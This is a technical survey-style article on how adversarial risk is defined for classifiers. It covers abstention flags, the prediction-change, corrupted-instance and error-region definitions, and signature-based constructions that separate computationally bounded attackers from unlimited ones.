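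For classifiers without flags, the difference between adversarial and standard risk is never negative. *Adversarial robustness for latent models* (2021) calls this difference boundary risk, and it measures how vulnerable the correctly labelled inputs are. Boundary risk equals g when there are no flags, and the two-case rule keeps this relationship when flags are allowed.

If the attackers have limited computing power, g becomes the largest share of correctly labelled inputs that any attacker in the class converts. The standard risk still counts in full if the attackers can query h on x first and leave x unchanged when the answer is wrong. That strategy makes sense only under the two-case rule. Under the single rule, an attacker who returns a flagged input unchanged loses the round, and would do better to search for a nearby point with an accepted wrong label.

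### Why the attacker must still be able to do nothing

The two-case rule prevents a reversal only if the attacker can leave inputs unchanged. Suppose an evaluator runs a program that alters every test image, even slightly. The case for unchanged inputs then never applies, and a false alarm counts only if the altered image gets a wrong label. In the example, if the program is otherwise as good as possible and can keep the 20 wrong labels wrong with a tiny change, the evaluator would report 4%, the same as under the single rule.

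Tramèr avoids this problem by building the test of the untampered input into the definition. The "robust risk with detection" at distance ε is

Pr[h(x) ≠ y, or some x̂ within distance ε of x has h(x̂) ∉ {y, ⋆}].

The first condition covers every input that h gets wrong or flags when there is no attack, which gives e + s. The second adds only the inputs that h labels correctly but that have an accepted wrong label within reach, which gives g. The total, e + s + g, equals the two-case score for attackers with unlimited computing power.

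The two definitions give the same risk here, although Tramèr takes the worst case for each input and Garg and colleagues take it over attack strategies. For attackers with limited computing power, Tramèr's figure can be higher.

Tramèr gives a slightly different reason for testing the untampered input, which is to exclude "pathological defenses that reject all inputs". Under this definition, a hypothesis that flags everything has a risk of 1.

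Later papers adopted the same measure. Chen, Raghuram and colleagues (2023), in *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection*, restate it and note that rejecting an untampered input is penalized, but they object that the measure lets a classifier reject inputs with even the tiniest change without penalty. *Two Heads are Actually Better than One* (2023) defines an error as either rejecting an untampered input or accepting an input and misclassifying it.

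Many papers on detecting attacks don't report this figure, but one can often find an upper limit for it. Tramèr adds the rate of false alarms, the rate of missed attacks and the classifier's error rate on ordinary inputs. This may count some inputs more than once, so the true figure can be lower. For a CIFAR-10 detector that Raghuram and colleagues published in 2021, the three rates are at most 20%, 19% and 5%, which gives a limit of 44%. Nearly half of that comes from false alarms, and a single-rule score could leave out most or all of them.

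### Two scores, two rankings

The choice of score can change which of two hypotheses looks better. Suppose the hypothesis in the 1,000-input example consists of an ordinary classifier and a detector that replaces some of the classifier's labels with flags. If we switch the detector off, the 50 flagged inputs get labels, and 30 of those labels are correct. The classifier then labels 960 inputs correctly and 40 wrongly. Suppose also that the attacker can convert 35 of the 960, up from 15 of the 930 with the detector on.

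| | Detector off | Detector on |
|---|---|---|
| Correct label, no attack | 960 | 930 |
| Wrong label, no attack | 40 | 20 |
| Flag, no attack | 0 | 50 |
| Correctly labelled inputs the attacker can convert | 35 | 15 |
| Flagged inputs the attacker can convert | 0 | 5 |
| **Standard risk** | **4%** | **7%** |
| **Single-rule score** | **7.5%** | **4%** |
| **Two-case score** | **7.5%** | **8.5%** |

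Under the single rule, the detector nearly halves the adversarial risk. Under the two-case rule, it makes matters slightly worse.

We can see why by following the 35 inputs that the attacker could convert with the detector off. With it on, the attacker can still convert 15 of them. Suppose that the detector makes 12 of the others safe, because it flags the altered versions but not the originals, and that it flags the last 8 even when nobody has altered them. The remaining 22 of its 30 false alarms on correctly labelled inputs must then fall on inputs that were safe to begin with. The detector has saved 12 inputs and lost 22, so the two-case score rises by 10 in 1,000. (The other 20 flags replace wrong labels, which were errors anyway.)

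The single-rule score doesn't count the 22 false alarms, so anyone who tunes a detector to minimise that score has no reason to avoid them. Under the two-case rule, a detector lowers the score only if it saves more inputs than it loses.

Laidlaw and Feizi's thresholds give a similar result. Under the single rule, the threshold of 8/255 is clearly the best of the three in the table, at 11.7%. The two-case scores depend on g, which would be zero for the thresholds of 4/255 and 8/255 if the margins were exact. A correctly labelled image without a flag has a signed margin above γ, and the attacker can succeed only if that margin is below ε − γ. When the threshold γ is at least half the budget ε, ε − γ is no larger than γ, so the attacker cannot succeed on these images.

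The two-case scores would then equal the standard risks, 37.1% for a threshold of 4/255 and 50.3% for 8/255. With no flags, the measured score is 50.9% under either rule. The 4/255 threshold is now far better than the other two options, and 8/255 is barely better than having no flags. However, 8/255 could beat 4/255 if the estimated margins are poor enough to leave a sizeable g at 4/255.

The same reasoning shows that the limit on the two-case score is lowest when the threshold γ is exactly half the budget ε. If γ is below half the budget, the score is at most F(ε − γ), which falls as γ rises. If γ is above half the budget, the score is F(γ), and raising γ only adds false alarms.

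### The case for the single rule

The sensible argument for the single rule is that an attack has failed if the system detects it. Laidlaw and Feizi give the examples of a medical model that asks for further tests when it suspects an attack, and a self-driving car that comes to a controlled stop or hands over to a person. In both cases, the system avoids acting on a wrong answer even though it doesn't know the right one. Laidlaw and Feizi therefore penalise abstaining on ordinary inputs but not on attacked ones.

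Yin, Rohde and Kolouri (2019), in *Adversarial Example Detection and Classification with Asymmetrical Adversarial Training*, make the same argument and say that a classifier has "properly handled" any altered input it rejects. They count a rejection against the classifier when they measure accuracy on ordinary inputs, but not when they measure error on altered inputs. They warn that the error no longer equals one minus the accuracy.

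This argument is convincing for inputs that an attacker has altered. It doesn't justify ignoring flags on unaltered inputs, such as when a medical model flags half of its healthy patients for further tests, because there was no attack to detect.

Still, the single-rule score is the right measure for the narrower question of how often a wrong label can get through during an attack. This matters to someone who will act on any label the system accepts and can handle any flag with little effort, whatever caused it. The score should be compared with e, the rate at which wrong labels get through without an attack. Since e + g + t is never less than e, an attack cannot lower this rate.

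In Laidlaw and Feizi's results, the attack raises the share of accepted wrong labels, as expected, from 7.0% to 29.2% at a threshold of 4/255 and from 2.6% to 11.7% at 8/255. The reversal appeared only because the standard risk included false alarms and the single-rule score did not.

Someone who uses the single-rule score still needs a way to stop a classifier from scoring well by abstaining. Carlini and colleagues advise anyone proposing a defence that abstains to report how abstaining affects accuracy on ordinary inputs, but this advice sets no limit on how much accuracy the defence may lose.

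In *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training*, Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2019) limit how often their classifier can reject ordinary inputs. It rejects inputs when its confidence is below a threshold, and they set that threshold so that it rejects at most 1% of the ordinary inputs it would have labelled correctly. They then measure errors under attack, leaving out inputs that the attacker cannot get past the threshold. The 1% limit rules out a classifier that rejects everything.

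Even so, adversarial risk can still come out slightly below standard risk. On handwritten digits, the network mislabels 0.3% of ordinary images when it cannot reject any. Its standard risk with the reject option is at least as high, because rejecting one of those images still counts as an error. Against an attacker who can redraw a border two pixels wide, the reported error is 0.2%. On a test of 1,000 images, a gap this small could easily be chance. Among the ordinary images that the network accepts, the error rate is 0.1%, so the like-for-like comparison again shows more errors under attack.

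Another option is to forbid flags during the test. *Robust Privacy* (2026) does this in experiments on attacks that use a model's answers to extract information. The model must always return a label, because abstaining would be a "trivial mitigation" in which the attack fails only because the model refused to answer. The paper does count abstentions in a separate experiment that measures how large a change the model can provably withstand, since leaving them out would overstate the guarantee.

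## Definitions of error that fall below standard risk without any flag

Adversarial risk can fall below standard risk even if the hypothesis h never raises a flag and the attacker is allowed to leave inputs unchanged. Whether it can depends on which answer the definition of error requires h to give on the altered input x′.

Diochnos and colleagues sort the published definitions by what h(x′) must differ from for the attack to succeed. They assume that every possible input, including any an attacker makes up, has one true label c(x). The risk is the probability that some x′ within the budget passes the test in the table.

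| Definition | The attack succeeds if | Risk at a budget of zero |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction change | h(x′) ≠ h(x) | 0 |
| Corrupted instance | h(x′) ≠ c(x) | Standard risk |
| Error region | h(x′) ≠ c(x′) | Standard risk |

Under the prediction-change definition, h errs if its answer changes when the input is altered, regardless of the true label. Under the corrupted-instance definition, which is the usual scoring method, h errs if it does not return the label of the original input. Under the error-region definition, h errs if it is wrong about the altered input itself. The error region is the set of inputs on which h and c disagree, and the attacker tries to move the input into that set.

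At a budget of zero, x′ equals x. The corrupted-instance and error-region tests then both become h(x) ≠ c(x), the definition of an ordinary error. A larger budget only gives the attacker more options, so neither risk can fall below standard risk. The prediction-change test becomes h(x) ≠ h(x), which is never true. Prediction-change risk therefore starts at zero, and it may or may not reach the standard risk as the budget grows.

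Suppose 30% of emails are spam and a constant classifier labels every email "not spam". Its standard risk is 30%, but its prediction-change risk is zero at every budget because no attack can change its output. Its corrupted-instance risk is 30% at every budget. Its error-region risk is at least 30%, and it rises if the attacker can turn a legitimate email into real spam, which the classifier would still label "not spam".

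*Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (Wang, Webb and Rainforth, 2019) raises this objection to prediction change and uses the corrupted-instance test instead. *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors* (2024) notes that a classifier that always gives the same answer is perfectly consistent, though its accuracy may be one divided by the number of classes. With ten equally common classes, its standard risk would be 90% and its prediction-change risk would be zero.

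### Errors that the attacker cannot change

A classifier doesn't have to be constant for this reversal to happen. As before, e is the share of inputs that h labels wrongly, which without flags is the whole standard risk, and g is the share that the attacker can turn from right to wrong. Let v be the share that h labels wrongly but for which the attacker can change its answer. Then

corrupted-instance risk = e + g,

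prediction-change risk = v + g.

The two tests agree on any input that h labels correctly, because h(x) and c(x) are equal there. Of the inputs that h gets wrong, the corrupted-instance test counts all, while the prediction-change test counts only those on which h's answer can change, even if the new answer is right.

Prediction-change risk is therefore below standard risk exactly when g is smaller than e − v, meaning that the errors the attacker cannot change outnumber the correct answers the attacker can spoil. The condition for a reversal caused by flags has the same form, with false alarms in place of errors.

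Prediction-change risk is lower than standard risk only when a classifier is wrong more often than the attack can change its predictions. Image classifiers under a strong attack usually don't meet this condition. For the first-ranked CIFAR-10 model on RobustBench, the attack turns about 20% of the model's answers from correct to wrong, so the prediction-change risk is at least 20%, compared with a standard risk of about 6%.

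Prediction-change risk is still useful alongside standard risk because together they bound the corrupted-instance risk, which is at least the larger of the two and at most their sum.

These formulas assume that the attacker makes the best move for each input. Liu (2026), in *Fundamental questions on robustness and accuracy for classical and quantum learning algorithms*, considers a fixed perturbation instead, such as noise. Let A be the accuracy on ordinary inputs and A\* the share of answers that the perturbation leaves unchanged. For data and classifiers in which all labels are equally common, Liu gives a formula for the accuracy on perturbed inputs, judged by the original labels. Rearranged, it is

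A × A\* + (1 − A) × (1 − A\*).

With two labels, the first term represents right answers that stay the same, and the second represents wrong answers that change and so become right. The formula assumes that errors and changes are unrelated, which may not hold for a real perturbation. If A is 40% and A\* is 70%, accuracy rises to 46%, so the error rate falls from 60% to 54%. Corrupted-instance error can also fall below standard risk if the attacker has to use one fixed perturbation, as when brightening every photograph corrected more errors than it caused.

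### A worked example with twenty bits

Diochnos and colleagues compare the three definitions on monotone conjunctions, which are rules that return 1 exactly when every bit on a certain list is 1. Suppose the true rule is "x₁ and x₂", but the learned rule h also requires 18 irrelevant bits to be 1. All inputs are equally likely, so the 20 bits that matter can form 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 equally likely patterns.

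The true label is 1 on a quarter of the patterns, or 262,144. h returns 1 on only one of them, the pattern with no zeros, and is wrong on the other 262,143. It is right on all the patterns whose true label is 0. The standard risk is therefore just under 25%.

Now suppose the attacker may flip up to three bits.

**Prediction change.** To change h's answer from 0 to 1, the attacker must flip every zero among the 20 bits. There are 20 patterns with one zero, 190 with two and 1,140 with three. The attacker can also change the answer on the all-ones pattern by flipping any bit. That makes 1,351 patterns in total, so the risk is about 0.13%.

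Under the **corrupted instance** definition, the 262,143 original errors count, and so does the all-ones pattern. The remaining patterns have a true label of 0, so the attacker must make h return 1, which again requires flipping every zero.

- If exactly one of x₁ and x₂ is 0, up to two of the irrelevant bits may also be 0. This gives 2 × (1 + 18 + 153) = 344 patterns.
- If both are 0, at most one irrelevant bit may be 0, which gives 1 + 18 = 19 patterns.

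The total is 262,507 patterns, or about 25.03%.

**Error region.** The attacker sets x₁ and x₂ to 1, which takes at most two flips and makes the true label 1. If any irrelevant bit is 0, h still returns 0. If they are all 1, the attacker also flips one to 0. This works on every pattern, so the risk is 100%.

The same counting gives the risks at other budgets.

| Flips allowed | Prediction change | Corrupted instance | Error region |
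|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 25.00% | 25.00% |
| 1 | 0.002% | 25.00% | 75.00% |
| 3 | 0.13% | 25.03% | 100% |
| 7 | 13.16% | 32.15% | 100% |
| 8 | 25.17% | 39.99% | 100% |

Prediction-change risk first exceeds the standard risk at eight flips. With fewer flips, this measure makes h look safer under attack than without one.

The 18 irrelevant bits make h wrong so often, and they also make its prediction hard to change. It returns 0 on all but one pattern, so it behaves almost like a constant classifier. An error-region attacker can succeed by changing the true label while h's prediction stays the same. On average, an attacker needs about one bit flip to succeed under the error-region definition, 7.75 under corrupted instance and 10 under prediction change.

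The simple learning algorithm FIND-S can produce hypotheses like this. It starts with a rule that requires every bit to be 1. For each training example labeled 1, it drops the requirement for any bit that is 0 in that example. Diochnos and colleagues ran it on 100-bit inputs with 7,232 training examples, with 500 runs for each length of the true rule. When the true rule had 20 or more bits, the label 1 was so rare that the training set almost never contained an example of it. Without such an example, the learned rule still required all 100 bits to be 1.

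For these hypotheses, the average number of flips was about 50 under the prediction-change and corrupted-instance definitions. Under the error-region definition, it was about half the number of bits in the true rule, so about 10 for a 20-bit rule. The standard risk for a 20-bit rule is only about one in a million, because both rules nearly always return 0. The formula for prediction-change risk still gives a value below the standard risk until the attacker can flip 27 bits.

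### Subtracting the original errors

Suggala and colleagues leave ordinary errors out of adversarial risk on purpose. They compare h with a base classifier that supplies the reference labels, such as a person looking at the images. If we take the true labels c as the reference, a change from x to x′ counts as adversarial only if it is within the budget and meets three conditions:

- h labels x correctly;
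- x and x′ have the same true label;
- h labels x′ wrongly.

Their adversarial risk is the share of inputs for which such a change exists. Equivalently, it is the average increase in loss when each input undergoes the worst permitted change that keeps its true label. An input that h already gets wrong contributes zero, since its loss is already at the maximum of 1.

This measures excess risk, the extra error that an attack causes. It can be below standard risk by design, and for the constant spam filter it is zero. In the twenty-bit example, only the all-ones pattern adds to the excess risk, however many bits the attacker can flip. On every other pattern that h labels correctly, the true label is 0, so the attacker would have to make h return 1. But h returns 1 only when x₁ and x₂ are both 1, and that would change the true label too. The excess risk is therefore about one in a million, compared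 with a standard risk of 25%.

Anyone who minimised the excess risk alone could choose a constant classifier. Suggala and colleagues instead minimise a weighted sum, much as Laidlaw and Feizi do for classifiers with flags:

standard risk + λ × excess risk.

With λ = 1, the sum in the twenty-bit example is exactly 25%, because the all-ones pattern brings it up to that figure. An attack then adds to the original errors and cannot remove any of them.

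Some earlier papers had argued that accuracy and robustness conflict. Suggala and colleagues chose this definition to settle whether a classifier can have both. They argue that the usual definition penalises a classifier for changing its answer even when the true label has changed too.

They prove that there is no conflict under their definition if the base classifier is Bayes optimal, meaning that it gives the most probable label for every input and so has the lowest possible standard risk. Its excess risk is also zero, because it cannot disagree with itself, so it minimises both terms of the sum. Any other hypothesis that minimises the sum must have the same standard risk as the base classifier, whatever the value of λ. This result applies when one can choose from all possible hypotheses. With a restricted set, such as straight-line boundaries, the hypothesis with the lowest standard risk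 may still have a high excess risk.

Without the condition that x and x′ have the same true label, the conflict can return. In an experiment with artificial data, the inputs came from two squares, and the best boundary ran down the middle of the gap between them, at a distance of 1 from each. The labels were noisy, so no classifier could have a standard risk below 30%. Training against attacks with a budget of up to 1 kept the standard risk at 30%. With larger budgets, the risk could rise above 30% if λ was large.

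A definition can also forbid changes to the true label without subtracting the original errors. *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (2025) does this by treating a change of zero as adversarial when the classifier is already wrong, so the resulting risk cannot be below standard risk. In the twenty-bit example it is exactly 25%, the same as the sum with λ = 1.

Many experiments report an attack success rate, which also leaves out the original errors. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, define it as the share of initially correct answers that become wrong. They obtain the accuracy under attack from

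accuracy under attack = ordinary accuracy × (1 − attack success rate).

If the ordinary accuracy is 60% and the attack success rate is 20%, the accuracy under attack is 48%. The success rate is half the standard risk of 40%, but the adversarial risk is 52%. A classifier can therefore have a low attack success rate and still be wrong most of the time under attack.

Estimating an attack's success rate correctly requires the classifier's answers on the original images. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) lacked the originals for some attacked datasets and used similar clean images instead. In a check on 36 models and 19 attacks, this method underestimated the success rate by an average of 3.09 percentage points. The method does not count cases where the attack corrects an original error, and these corrections make the overall fall in accuracy look smaller.

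### When the definitions agree

Prediction-change and corrupted-instance risk are equal if h labels every untampered input correctly. Corrupted-instance and error-region risk are equal if no change within the budget can alter the true label. When both conditions hold, all three risks equal the excess risk defined by Suggala and colleagues. Standard risk is then zero, so adversarial risk cannot fall below it.

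Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues say that the three definitions are nearly equivalent in practice, because classifiers are often accurate and small changes rarely alter the true label. This is reasonable for prediction change and corrupted instance, whose risks never differ by more than the standard risk. For a classifier with a standard risk of 1%, they are at most one percentage point apart. Either one can differ from error-region risk by more than the standard risk, depending on how often the attacker can change the true label.

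For some kinds of input, a small change can easily alter the correct answer. *Analysis of Robustness of a Large Game Corpus* (2025) examines game levels in which removing one key tile can determine whether a player can finish the level. A classifier that predicts whether a level is solvable should change its answer when removing a tile changes the level's solvability, but this counts as a failure under the prediction-change and corrupted-instance definitions.

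For photographs, Suggala and colleagues cite a study in which people judged altered images. It suggests that changes larger than the usual perturbation budgets can alter the true label of a CIFAR-10 image. When Suggala and colleagues wrote, it was still uncertain whether the usual budgets were small enough to prevent this.

### Exact and constant in the ball

*On the Hardness of Robust Classification* (Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues, 2019) uses other names for two of these definitions. Its "exact-in-the-ball" risk is error-region risk, because h must agree with c at every point in the ball around x. Its "constant-in-the-ball" risk is corrupted-instance risk, because h must return c(x) throughout the ball. A classifier that returns the same wrong label throughout the ball still fails this second requirement, so the definition differs from prediction-change risk, although its name could suggest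 otherwise.

Neither risk can be below standard risk, but constant-in-the-ball risk can be high even for a perfect classifier. Suppose h is the true rule "x₁ and x₂" and the attacker may flip one bit. On the quarter of inputs where both bits are 1, flipping either bit changes the label. On the half where exactly one bit is 1, flipping the 0 changes the label. The constant-in-the-ball risk is therefore 75%, although h labels every input correctly, altered or not.

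A classifier that always returns 0 has a constant-in-the-ball risk of 25%, so this measure ranks it above the true rule. *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* (Gourdeau, 2023) proves that the same happens for every monotone conjunction when all inputs are equally likely. The result is similar for parity rules, which depend on whether the number of ones in a chosen set of bits is odd or even. Flipping any one of those bits changes the label, so the true rule has a risk of 100%, while a constant classifier has a risk of 50%.

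Gourdeau and colleagues prefer exact-in-the-ball risk for this reason. They later say in *When are Local Queries Useful for Robust Learning?* (Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues, 2022) that the choice should depend on the problem. Constant-in-the-ball risk may suit problems where inputs with different labels are far apart, and exact-in-the-ball risk may suit those where many inputs lie close to a true boundary. *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition* (2022) applies a similar idea to classifiers that output probabilities. Under its definition, the predicted probabilities at x′ should match the true ones at x′, whereas the usual definition encourages them to match the true ones at x.

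Exact-in-the-ball risk is hard to compute in practice because it requires the true labels of altered inputs. Wang and colleagues say that these are usually unavailable, and ordinary training data may not determine them. Gourdeau and colleagues give an example in which the first two bits of every untampered input are equal, and the true rule copies either the first bit or the second. Untampered inputs alone are not enough to tell which. If h copies the first bit, its standard risk is zero under either rule. When an adversary can flip one bit, the exact-in-the-ball risk of h is zero if the true rule also copies the first bit, but 100% if it copies the second. The constant-in-the-ball risk is 100% under either rule, and one can compute it without knowing which is true.

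## What flags achieve against attackers with limited computation

A hypothesis can get a low adversarial risk under the single rule by flagging many ordinary inputs. Flags can also lower the risk by stopping attacks, and this reduction counts in full under either rule if the flags cause no false alarms. Garg and colleagues construct a classifier whose flags do this, but only against attackers with limited computation. An attacker with unlimited computing power and a slightly larger budget can fool the classifier at least as often as if it had no flags.

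### Feasible attacks

Cryptography depends on the same distinction between possible attacks and feasible ones. If a short key encrypts a much longer message, someone with unlimited computing power can break the encryption, for example by trying every key, but the encryption is still useful because this would take far too long in practice. Garg and colleagues ask whether classifiers could benefit in the same way, so that harmful changes to an input exist but no feasible search finds them.

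The setting is a family of problems, one for each value of a size parameter n, which sets the input length. An attacker is computationally bounded if the size of its circuit grows no faster than some polynomial in n, such as n² or n¹⁰. A probability is negligible if, as n grows, it eventually falls below 1 divided by every polynomial in n. For example, 2⁻ⁿ is negligible but 1/n² is not.

A hypothesis is computationally robust with risk at most R(n) if, for every polynomial s,

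AdvRisk(h; b-bounded circuits of size s) ≤ R(n) + a negligible term.

The extra term allows for the tiny chance that an attacker guesses a secret correctly. In the 2020 version of the paper, Garg and colleagues add that it covers cases where n is small and a large polynomial allows as much computation as an unlimited attacker would need.

Limiting the attacker's computation does not help with every problem. *Can Adversarially Robust Learning Leverage Computational Hardness?* (Mahloujifar and Mahmoody, 2018) studies inputs whose n coordinates are independent, such as a string of coin tosses, using Hamming distance and the error-region definition. If a hypothesis errs on a constant share of these inputs, a polynomial-time attacker can make it err on almost all of them by changing on the order of √n coordinates. For a million coordinates, that is on the order of 1,000 changes.

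The inputs that Garg and colleagues use are different because each carries a digital signature, which depends on the rest of the input.

### Signatures and error-correcting codes

A digital signature scheme consists of three algorithms:

- **Key generation** produces a secret signing key and a matching public verification key.
- **Signing** uses the signing key to compute a signature for a message.
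- **Verification** uses the verification key to check whether a signature is valid for a message.

A signature made with the right signing key always passes verification. The security game is the one described earlier, except that Garg and colleagues need only a one-time scheme. In this scheme, the attacker sees the verification key and gets a signature for one message, and a valid signature for any other message is a forgery.

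An attacker with unlimited computing power can forge a signature by trying every string of the right length until one passes verification. Security therefore depends on the computational assumption that one-way functions exist. These functions are easy to compute but hard to invert, and most of cryptography relies on them.

The construction needs short signatures, whose length grows only as a power of log n. For example, if the length is (log₂ n)² bits and n is 2²⁰, or about a million, a signature has 400 bits and there are about 10¹²⁰ candidates to try. For signatures of this length, the number of candidates is n raised to the power log₂ n, which grows faster than any polynomial in n. For signatures this short to be secure, Garg and colleagues assume one-way functions that take exponential time to invert.

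They also use an error-correcting code, which adds redundancy to a message so that a reader can recover it even if some bits change. A simple code repeats every bit five times, so 10 becomes 1111100000. Taking the majority in each block of five recovers the message after any two changes. But three changes in the same block make the reader get that bit wrong, however long the message is. Better codes spread the information about each bit over the whole string. They can recover the message after changes to a fixed share of the string, say 5%, wherever the changes fall. The encoded string is only a constant factor longer than the message.

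### Signing every input

The construction starts from any classification problem and a classifier h that has standard risk α and may be easy to attack. In a first attempt, whoever supplies the inputs signs each x with the same signing key and attaches the signature σ. The new classifier checks the signature, returns h(x) if it is valid and raises a flag if it is not. An attacker who changes x has to forge a signature for the new version. Changing only σ doesn't help the attacker, because the classifier either returns h(x) as before or raises a flag.

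This version has two problems. First, the classifier needs the verification key, but in the usual set-up a learner receives only labelled examples. If we could give the learner extra information, we could give it a robust classifier, and it would have nothing to learn. Second, only the holder of the secret signing key could generate examples, whereas Garg and colleagues want a distribution that anyone can sample efficiently.

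They solve both problems by generating a fresh pair of keys for every input and attaching the verification key to the input. Each input then carries everything the classifier needs to check it, and anyone can generate new examples.

However, if the key is fresh, the attacker can generate another pair of keys, sign a changed input with the new signing key, and replace both the signature and the verification key. The new signature would pass the classifier's check. To prevent this, Garg and colleagues encode the verification key with an error-correcting code before attaching it. The classifier can then recover the original key unless the attacker can change more bits than the code corrects.

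The finished construction (Construction 7 in the 2019 version) works as follows.

1. Draw a pair (x, y) from the original problem and generate a fresh pair of keys.
2. Sign x to get σ, and encode the verification key as a string v of n bits.
3. The new input is (x, σ, v), and its label is still y.
4. The new classifier decodes v and checks whether σ is a valid signature for x. If so, it returns h(x), and otherwise it raises a flag.

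We can call this the signed classifier.

### The risk under each kind of attacker

Let B be the number of changes the code can correct, which grows in proportion to n, and let ℓ be the signature length. The main theorem (Theorem 8 in the 2019 version) compares the two kinds of attacker.

When there is no attack, every input has a valid signature, so the signed classifier always returns h(x). Its standard risk is α, the same as h's.

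Against a computationally bounded attacker with budget B, the adversarial risk is at most α plus a negligible term. To prove this, suppose the attacker returns (x′, σ′, v′).

1. The attacker has made at most B changes in total, so v′ still decodes to the original verification key.
2. If x′ = x, the classifier returns either h(x) or a flag. The attacker can win only if h(x) was already wrong, which has probability α.
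3. If x′ differs from x, the attacker can win only if σ′ is a valid signature for x′ under the original key. The attacker has seen a signature only for x, so this would be a forgery, and its probability is negligible.

The third step works because a forger could use any attacker who often succeeded this way to break the signature scheme. The forger would draw x, ask for its signature, encode the verification key and pass everything to the attacker, whose reply would contain the forgery. The forger would also have to answer the attacker's queries to the classifier and supply new examples. Both are feasible if h is easy to compute and the original distribution is easy to sample.

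Against an attacker with unlimited computing power and a budget of b + ℓ, the adversarial risk is at least that of the original h against an unlimited attacker with a budget of b. The attacker first finds an x′ within distance b of x that h labels wrongly. It then tries every possible signature until it finds one that is valid for x′. A valid signature must exist because the signing key could have produced one. Replacing the signature takes at most ℓ changes and leaves the key unchanged, so the classifier accepts the input and returns the wrong label.

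Suppose that h is wrong on 2% of ordinary inputs, and that an attacker with unlimited computation can raise its error rate to 60% by changing 10 bits. Suppose also that n is 2²⁰, signatures are 400 bits long, and the code corrects changes to 5% of the encoded key.

| Attacker | Bits the attacker may change | Adversarial risk of the signed classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Trivial | 0 | 2% |
| Computationally bounded | 52,428 | 2% plus a negligible term |
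| Unlimited computing power | 410 | At least 60% |

These figures only illustrate the gap between the two kinds of attacker at one value of n, since the theorem describes what happens as n grows. An uncompressed CIFAR-10 photograph is 24,576 bits, so the computationally bounded attacker could replace the whole picture and still only get a flag. The unlimited attacker succeeds with less than 1% of that budget.

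The signed classifier raises no false alarms, so the single-rule and two-case scores agree. Its adversarial risk against computationally bounded attackers is at least its standard risk and exceeds it by at most the negligible term.

### The same gap without flags

Changing a single bit of x makes the signed classifier raise a flag, so an attacker can easily stop it from answering. Some systems can't accept this. Garg and colleagues give the example of a classifier that must label traffic signs in real time. For such cases they provide another construction (Construction 13 in the 2019 version), which never raises a flag.

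The labels 0 and 1 are equally common. Each input contains an encoded version of x, an encoded verification key and n copies of a string σ. If the label is 1, σ is a valid signature for x. If the label is 0, σ is a random string that is not a valid signature. The classifier decodes x and the key, then returns 1 if at least one of the n copies is a valid signature and 0 otherwise. Its standard risk is 0.

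Suppose the attacker's budget is small enough for the codes to correct any changes to x and the key. To turn a 1 into a 0, the attacker has to spoil all n copies of the signature, which takes at least n changes, more than the budget allows. To turn a 0 into a 1, the attacker needs only one valid signature, but would have to forge it. The adversarial risk against computationally bounded attackers is therefore negligible.

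An unlimited attacker can find a valid signature by trying every candidate, then write it over one of the copies. This takes at most ℓ changes and works on every input with the label 0. The classifier then returns 1 for every input, so its adversarial risk is at least 1/2, no better than random guessing.

The gap between the two kinds of attacker therefore doesn't depend on flags. But the label here is whether the signature is valid, so this construction can't be applied to an existing task such as recognising photographs. The signed classifier works with any existing problem and any h, although it has to change the inputs.

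### Problems that no efficient learner can learn robustly

The 60% risk in the example might only mean that h was a poor choice. If h were robust against unlimited attackers, the signed classifier would be too. For some problems, Garg and colleagues cannot rule out a robust h. People usually label a photograph correctly after a small change, for instance, so a robust way of labelling photographs exists.

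They therefore consider only classifiers that an efficient learner can find. They start from a problem that no efficient learner can learn robustly and sign its inputs. In the resulting problem, attackers with unlimited computation can fool any classifier an efficient learner produces, but some classifier withstands computationally bounded attackers (Corollary 9 in the 2019 version). Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss (2025), in *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?*, summarise the earlier paper as showing that no classifier withstands unlimited attackers, which is stronger than the corollary.

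Bubeck, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples from Cryptographic Pseudo-Random Generators*, construct a suitable starting problem. A pseudorandom generator stretches a short random string into a longer one that no efficient algorithm can tell apart from truly random bits. Theirs has a trapdoor, a secret that lets its holder tell the difference. The secret is a pair of large prime numbers, and everyone else knows only their product.

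*Computational Limitations in Robust Classification and Win-Win Results* (Degwekar, Nakkiran and Vaikuntanathan, 2019) describes a problem in which an input labelled 0 is a 0 followed by the generator's output, and an input labelled 1 is a 1 followed by random bits. A learner can classify every ordinary input correctly by reading the first bit. But an attacker can change the first bit of every input labelled 1 to a 0. The hypothesis must then rely on the remaining bits, and without the trapdoor it can do no better than guess.

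Degwekar and colleagues note that even with the trapdoor, the known efficient classifier for this problem can withstand changes to only a constant number of bits. Assuming only that one-way functions exist, they build other problems that are just as hard to learn robustly. For these problems, an efficient classifier can withstand changes to an eighth of the bits, but no efficient learner can find one that does much better than chance against such changes.

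Flags do not help the learner under the two-case rule. Suppose that when an input begins with 0, the hypothesis returns 0 70% of the time, returns 1 10% of the time and raises a flag 20% of the time. These shares must be almost the same for inputs labelled 0 and for inputs labelled 1 whose first bit the attacker has changed, because the hypothesis can't distinguish the two. The attacker leaves the inputs labelled 0 unchanged and wins on the 30% that the hypothesis flags or labels 1. It changes the first bit of the inputs labelled 1 and wins on the 70% that the hypothesis labels 0. The average is 50%, and any other split gives the same average. Under the single rule, no problem would be hard to learn robustly, because a hypothesis that flags every input scores 0.

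Garg and colleagues state the corollary with an adversarial risk of almost 1 for every efficient learner. This is too high for a problem with two labels, because a constant classifier that returns the more common label is right at least half the time, whatever the attacker does. The examples from Bubeck, Degwekar and their colleagues support a risk of about 1/2, which still makes the answers worthless. A risk close to 1 for every learner would require a problem with very many labels.

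### Why the gap requires hard problems

Limiting the attacker's computation makes no difference if harmful changes are always easy to find when they exist. Garg and colleagues turn this observation into a theorem (Theorem 18 in the 2019 version) about NP, the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check. A standard example is satisfiability, the problem of setting each variable in a logical formula to true or false so that the whole formula is true. One can efficiently translate any other problem in NP into this form.

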